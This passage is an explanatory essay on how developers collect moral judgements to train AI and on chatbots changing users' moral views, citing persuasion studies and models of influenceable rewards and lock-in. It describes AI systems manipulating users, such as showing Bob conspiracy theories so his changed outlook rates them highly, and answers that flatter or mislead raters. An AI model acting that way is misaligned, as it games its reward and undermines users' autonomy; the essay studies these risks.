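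People who start from what they already believe may never get very far from it. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* reports that the method's supporters deny it is especially conservative and think it can handle large revisions. It also discusses the opposing concern that people won't make large but needed changes unless something outside dislodges their view, as the course did for Ruth.

Written principles are useful to a developer because anyone can read and dispute them, and they can also steer a model effectively. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 language models 1,730 dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as whether a woman should tell her sister-in-law that her husband is cheating. Stating which value matters more, such as truth over loyalty, guided the models' choices more effectively than showing them up to ten examples. The models are now old,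 and the rules named exactly the two values at stake, which real principles seldom do.

Principles that many people can agree on are often too vague to help. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise a 2023 project in which Anthropic used principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. One of these was "The AI should always do the right thing." A more specific principle would give more guidance about the steak, but it would also be more likely to conflict with another principle. Griffiths and his co-authors found that predictions from principles tend to fail when the principles conflict. Developers can revise the principles as these conflicts come up, but someone still has to judge which answer was wrong.

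### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers ask people the wrong question when they ask which of two answers they prefer. A rater may be judging whether an answer is true, whether it is kind, whether she agrees with it or whether a chatbot should be saying it at all, and her choice combines all of these into one comparison. She may have no way to trade them off, since some values have no common measure. The standard theory of rational choice also requires only that people pursue their preferences consistently, so it doesn't rule out unacceptable preferences, such as wanting other people to suffer.

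They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, like a good doctor or librarian, has duties that don't depend on what each client wants. If Ruth asks about the steak, the standard might require an assistant to describe honestly how the animal lived and what people on each side think, and leave the decision to her.

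This would make the choice between first reactions and considered judgements less important, because people who disagree about meat might still agree about what an assistant should do. The choice would still matter, though, since people negotiating a standard also have intuitions. If they all think that steak raises no moral question, they won't think to require the assistant to mention the farm it came from.

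### One steak, four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to eat a factory-farmed steak that a friend has cooked for her. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred the answer that it is fine, but only 40% did after a week of reading and discussion. The last two rows of the table involve further guesses about what an ideal reflection would show and which principle people would settle on.

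| What the system learns from | What the developer finds | What the chatbot might answer |
|---|---|---|
| First reactions | 70% say it is fine | Go ahead |
| Considered judgements | 60% say it is wrong | Probably wrong, though many people who have thought about it disagree |
| Predicted ideal reflection | The predictions agree that factory farming is cruel, but not on whether a guest should refuse | Factory farming is wrong, but no verdict on tonight's dinner |
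| Written principles | People settle on "don't support serious suffering for a minor pleasure" | Wrong, unless there is a serious need, such as having nothing else to eat |

If the friend then says that the steak was grown in a laboratory, the chatbot with the written principle has an obvious reason to change its answer. A system trained only on verdicts about ordinary steak might keep condemning it, because the labels don't show why people objected.

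### If reflection mostly teaches people to override their intuitions

The choice between the first two rows depends partly on what education does. If it mostly produces override, then a year after the discussions the raters would still tend to find the steak fine when hurried and call it wrong when they had time. The developer could use their first reactions to help predict what people will be tempted to order or what news will shock them, and their considered judgements to learn what people are prepared to defend. A system that plans a canteen's menu may need both kinds of judgement.

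If reflection instead retrains people's intuitions, their quick and slow answers should converge with time. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, with a rate of 0.1, about half of the gap would remain after seven relevant experiences and an eighth after twenty. Quick answers from people with enough of the right experience would then be nearly as good as slow ones, and much cheaper to collect. The developer could therefore focus less on giving raters time to reflect and more on choosing raters with that experience.

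The students in Oktar and colleagues' study reported relying less on intuition when they changed their views. This hints that they were overriding their intuitions rather than changing them, but the evidence is too weak to build a system on. A developer could prepare for either possibility by using the two-response design on some raters, with a week's reflection between the quick and slow answers, and repeating it a few months later. If the gap between the answers has narrowed, the developer would need to check which ones moved, because slow answers that have returned to where they started would suggest that the lesson has worn off.

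### When reflection rationalises a bias

All of this assumes that reflection improves people's judgements, but it can also give them better arguments for their biases. An example is the participant in the kidney study who resents drinkers because her flatmate keeps waking her up. If a chatbot asks why she passed over a patient who used to drink, she may say that people should answer for their past choices. She will probably then feel more confident in her choice, because she has a respectable principle to support it.

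A system that learns from explanations could make this worse. It would learn only that she turned down one drinker if it had just her label, but her explanation would teach it a rule about responsibility, which it may apply to smokers, motorcyclists and people who skipped their check-ups. If she was confabulating, it has learned a rule she never followed.

Sauer's second mark of a genuine reason suggests a check. The chatbot could describe a patient who damaged his kidneys in a reckless skiing accident. If she judges him just as harshly, responsibility probably does matter to her. If she sympathises with the skier and looks for a new reason to reject the drinker, her explanation should carry less weight. The check is not decisive, because skiing and drinking may differ in a relevant way that she hasn't yet put into words.

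### Who chooses the teaching

Anyone who collects considered judgements also has to decide what people should consider. An animal charity and a farmers' union could each prepare an accurate week of reading about beef, and raters might reach opposite views depending on which they read. Klingefjord and colleagues object to briefings by experts whom organisers choose in advance, because this may leave out people whose experience nobody has recognised yet. But GPT-4 wrote the stories in their own method, and a language model suggested what else to think about in Blair and colleagues' system, so a model still influenced what people considered in both.

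As a precaution, developers can assign raters at random to different teachers. Suppose that, after a week, 35% of the charity's readers and 60% of the union's readers say that the steak is fine. Calling either figure "the considered judgement" would hide how much it depends on who chose the reading. If the groups then swap materials and end up close together, the developer has some reason to trust the result. If they stay apart because their answers still depend on what they read first, then Carlsmith's problem arises within two weeks of reading as well as in an imagined thousand years of reflection.

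## When the system changes the intuitions it learns from

A developer who wants considered judgements could have a chatbot supply the week of reading, instead of a charity or a farmers' union. But the chatbot learned from people's earlier judgements, so it would be teaching the people who are supposed to correct it. This can also happen unplanned. Suppose Ruth and many others tell a system that eating steak is fine, and developers train it on their answers. The system then tells new users the same thing. Some of them come to agree, and their answers train the next version. The developer may mistake the growing agreement for independent support, although part of it results from the system's own advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* similarly warns that a chatbot which adopts its users' moral leanings is likely to reinforce them.

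The feedback loop matters only if people change their moral judgements after talking to a system and those changes last long enough to reach the training data.

### Advice with and without reasons

An early experiment suggested that people readily follow a chatbot's moral advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that in December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT was asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers showed Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley case. Among those who were asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved after advice in favour and 25% after advice against. Yet 80% of all participants said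 they would have given the same verdict without the advice.

These figures may overstate the effect. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the advice and its source, and people who took the advice seriously were probably more likely to remember it.

ChatGPT had given reasons for its advice, and these might have persuaded people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the footbridge experiment with 1,269 people and deleted the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation.

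| Advice from ChatGPT | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no detectable difference, whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". But among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument found the advice more plausible (4.3 against 3.5, on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it and justify their choice afterwards, as Haidt would expect. The arguments were brief and fairly shallow, so a better one might have had more effect.

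*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. In the study, 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers had a large effect, swaying participants about as much as a human majority did.

### Longer conversations and later judgements

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to reason from moral rules, the other to seek the greatest overall well-being. The researchers then used each person's verdicts to estimate how strongly she leaned towards rules and towards good outcomes, and tested participants again weeks later.

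Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules than the other group did, by 0.90 of a standard deviation. This puts the average member of the first group above about 82% of the second. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53, which puts the average member above about 70%. The second group leaned more towards good outcomes, by 0.98 of a standard deviation at first and 0.73 two weeks later.

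Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered what the chatbot said about each one. A second experiment, with 274 people, suggests a somewhat wider effect. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and a stronger leaning predicted less willingness to vote for policies the chatbot had never discussed, such as mandatory vaccination.

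In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued against each person's view, for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the scale and for severity if it was below. Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Among them, the arguments for leniency had lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.0, and the ratings were now 6.8. The arguments for severity had raised ratings from 3.2 to 4.4, which were now 4.7, though only 26 people provided these figures.

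The design makes these changes hard to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. The average rating for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same, but it combined high and low ratings, so a fall in the high ones could have hidden a rise in the low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out movement towards the middle as the explanation, but the sample is small enough that someone should repeat the study.

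The largest of these projects, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured how persuasive recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are on policies and donations, in four experiments with 6,923 people. A typical conversation about a British policy lasted 14 minutes. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised agreement with the policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters raised it by 8 and professional canvassers by 7.

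When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

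None of this is evidence that anyone's moral intuitions changed, since new facts about a policy or a charity could explain the effects on opinions and gifts. Lyu's and Teng's experiments dealt with moral verdicts, but they did not test quick reactions either.

But even a temporary change could affect training. A developer who asks for ratings at the end of a conversation collects them when the system's influence is near its peak. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the recorded change would be gone within a year, but the next version would already have learned from it. And people who use a chatbot every day may never spend ten months away from its influence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, points out that researchers would need to repeat the advice across many dilemmas to see whether people eventually adopt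 an adviser's moral outlook.

### When a system can change the standard it is judged by

Standard training assumes that a person's values stay fixed while a system learns to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They call their setting a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process and write it as

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

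S is the set of situations the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of outlooks the person might have, where an outlook θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s when her outlook is θ, will lead to situation s′ and outlook θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is how highly she rates, from outlook θ, the move from s to s′ by action a. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

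In their simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts with an ordinary outlook and rates seeing the theories at −100. They turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. Doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook, and we can count it as 0. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. Whether this counts as a success depends on which outlook we use to rate each step.

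| Outlook used to rate each step | Total for showing them three times | Best policy for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's outlook at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show them |
| Bob's outlook at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Show them |
| Bob's outlook at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the first row. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the second, because raters compare answers after reading them and can end up preferring one that flatters or misleads them. Using Bob's first outlook protects him in this example. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would push him back towards those beliefs if he began to doubt them.

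Suppose we keep the numbers but change the story. Ruth hates reading about slaughterhouses, but after reading one article she values knowing what happens there. The two objectives that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would now educate Ruth, and the one that protected Bob would prevent that. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story can make an influence seem welcome without changing the mathematics.

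They consider five other objectives, including these four. A system could rate each step by the outlook Ruth would have had without the system, but then it wouldn't help her reach a better one. A stricter rule would forbid the system to change how her outlook naturally develops at all, which would rule out a good tutor. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait. Developers could select one outlook as correct, such as the one Ruth would reach after ideal reflection, if they knew which it was.

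The last objective lets the system act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every outlook the person might come to have. It is the safest objective, but it permits only inaction in Bob's and Ruth's cases, because acting would be worse than doing nothing when judged by their first outlook.

### Moral change over centuries

Since no fixed choice of outlook works everywhere, a developer might try to model how outlooks change. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century. They trained two language models on each century's text to stand in for people of the time. In one test, a system has to keep up with the stand-ins' values as the centuries pass, and in another it has to predict later values. In a third, the stand-ins also learn from the system, and the researchers measure how close the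 stand-ins' values come to those of later centuries.

Some of the systems retrained on each century's preferences, while others extended the trend from earlier centuries. Neither approach was consistently better, and the researchers call their results exploratory. Nearly all the documents were in English, and the stand-ins could reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

Two of the tests also treat closeness to later values as progress. This seems right for the abolition of slavery. But suppose each generation had become more relaxed about eating meat only because meat got cheaper. A system that extended the trend would do well on these tests without finding any moral reason for the change. To predict progress rather than change, it would need to learn why people changed their minds and whether their reasons were good.

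### How a loop could lock views in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the opposite danger, that feedback between people and AI will stop views from changing. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from a system that combines everyone's estimates. Each person treats the system as an independent source, although its answer already includes her estimate. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes too confident, and the system then learns from her inflated confidence.

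Suppose there are N − 1 users. The system gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the system's estimate a weight of λ₂. The group fails to settle on the truth, however much evidence its members gather, if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.10, the product is 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a false answer. The result assumes that users never talk to one another, that nobody corrects for the double counting, and that there is a quantity everyone can observe independently. It is unclear what that quantity would be in a dispute about steak.

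The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views on topics from an online debate forum. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme. This illustrates how views could lock in, but real people may not defer to an authority the way a language model does when told to trust it.

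Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT over a year, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Over time, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine, which is what they would expect if each new version fed people's ideas back to them. But when they followed the heaviest users individually, the decline on that measure could have been due to chance. They say they don't know why variety dropped. A drop in variety also doesn't necessarily mean that people agree more, because they may just be writing about fewer subjects.

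### Can a designer check whether a system educates people?

A chatbot's influence counts as education, rather than mere change, only if it works through reasons the person could examine and reject. The advice about the footbridge seems to fail this test, since it worked just as well without the argument.

The conversations about policies are harder to classify. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and facts about a policy can be good reasons to support it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up. Someone who receives a 300-word reply within a second probably won't check every claim in it, even if she could in principle.

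A designer can test for this by removing the reasons, as Krügel and colleagues did, or by giving some volunteers a flawed argument to see whether it persuades them less. She could also refute the chatbot's reason a week later and see whether people reconsider, as in Sauer's test for a genuine reason. She can learn from these experiments how a system tends to influence people, but not whether it educated Ruth on a particular evening. Asking Ruth may not settle it either. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants thought the advice had made no difference to them, and Bob would probably be grateful to have learned what he believes is the truth.

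To detect the loop, the designer needs judgements that the system has not influenced. She could keep a set collected before its release, then check whether regular users drift towards the system's answers faster than people who rarely use chatbots. Those who rarely use chatbots may differ from regular users in other ways, however, and they may be hard to find, since Teng and colleagues report that an estimated 900 million people use ChatGPT every week.

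AI could also help people examine their moral views through dialogue, acting as the kind of Socratic assistant that the philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be less defensive with a chatbot because they don't suspect it of a hidden agenda, and that it can tailor examples and counterarguments to their questions. The same trust would make a biased chatbot more dangerous. Krügel and colleagues recommend asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, which would make it easier to notice when it has left something out.

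The chatbots in the experiments above gave verdicts or argued for a side, so we can't infer much from the results about a chatbot that mainly asks questions. If Ruth told such a chatbot that steak is fine, it might ask whether she would feel the same about eating a dog, and what she would need to learn to change her mind. It could still steer her by asking about the animal but not about the friend who cooked dinner. But Ruth would have to supply the reasons herself, and the chatbot could ask her to look for the weakest one before she gave her verdict.
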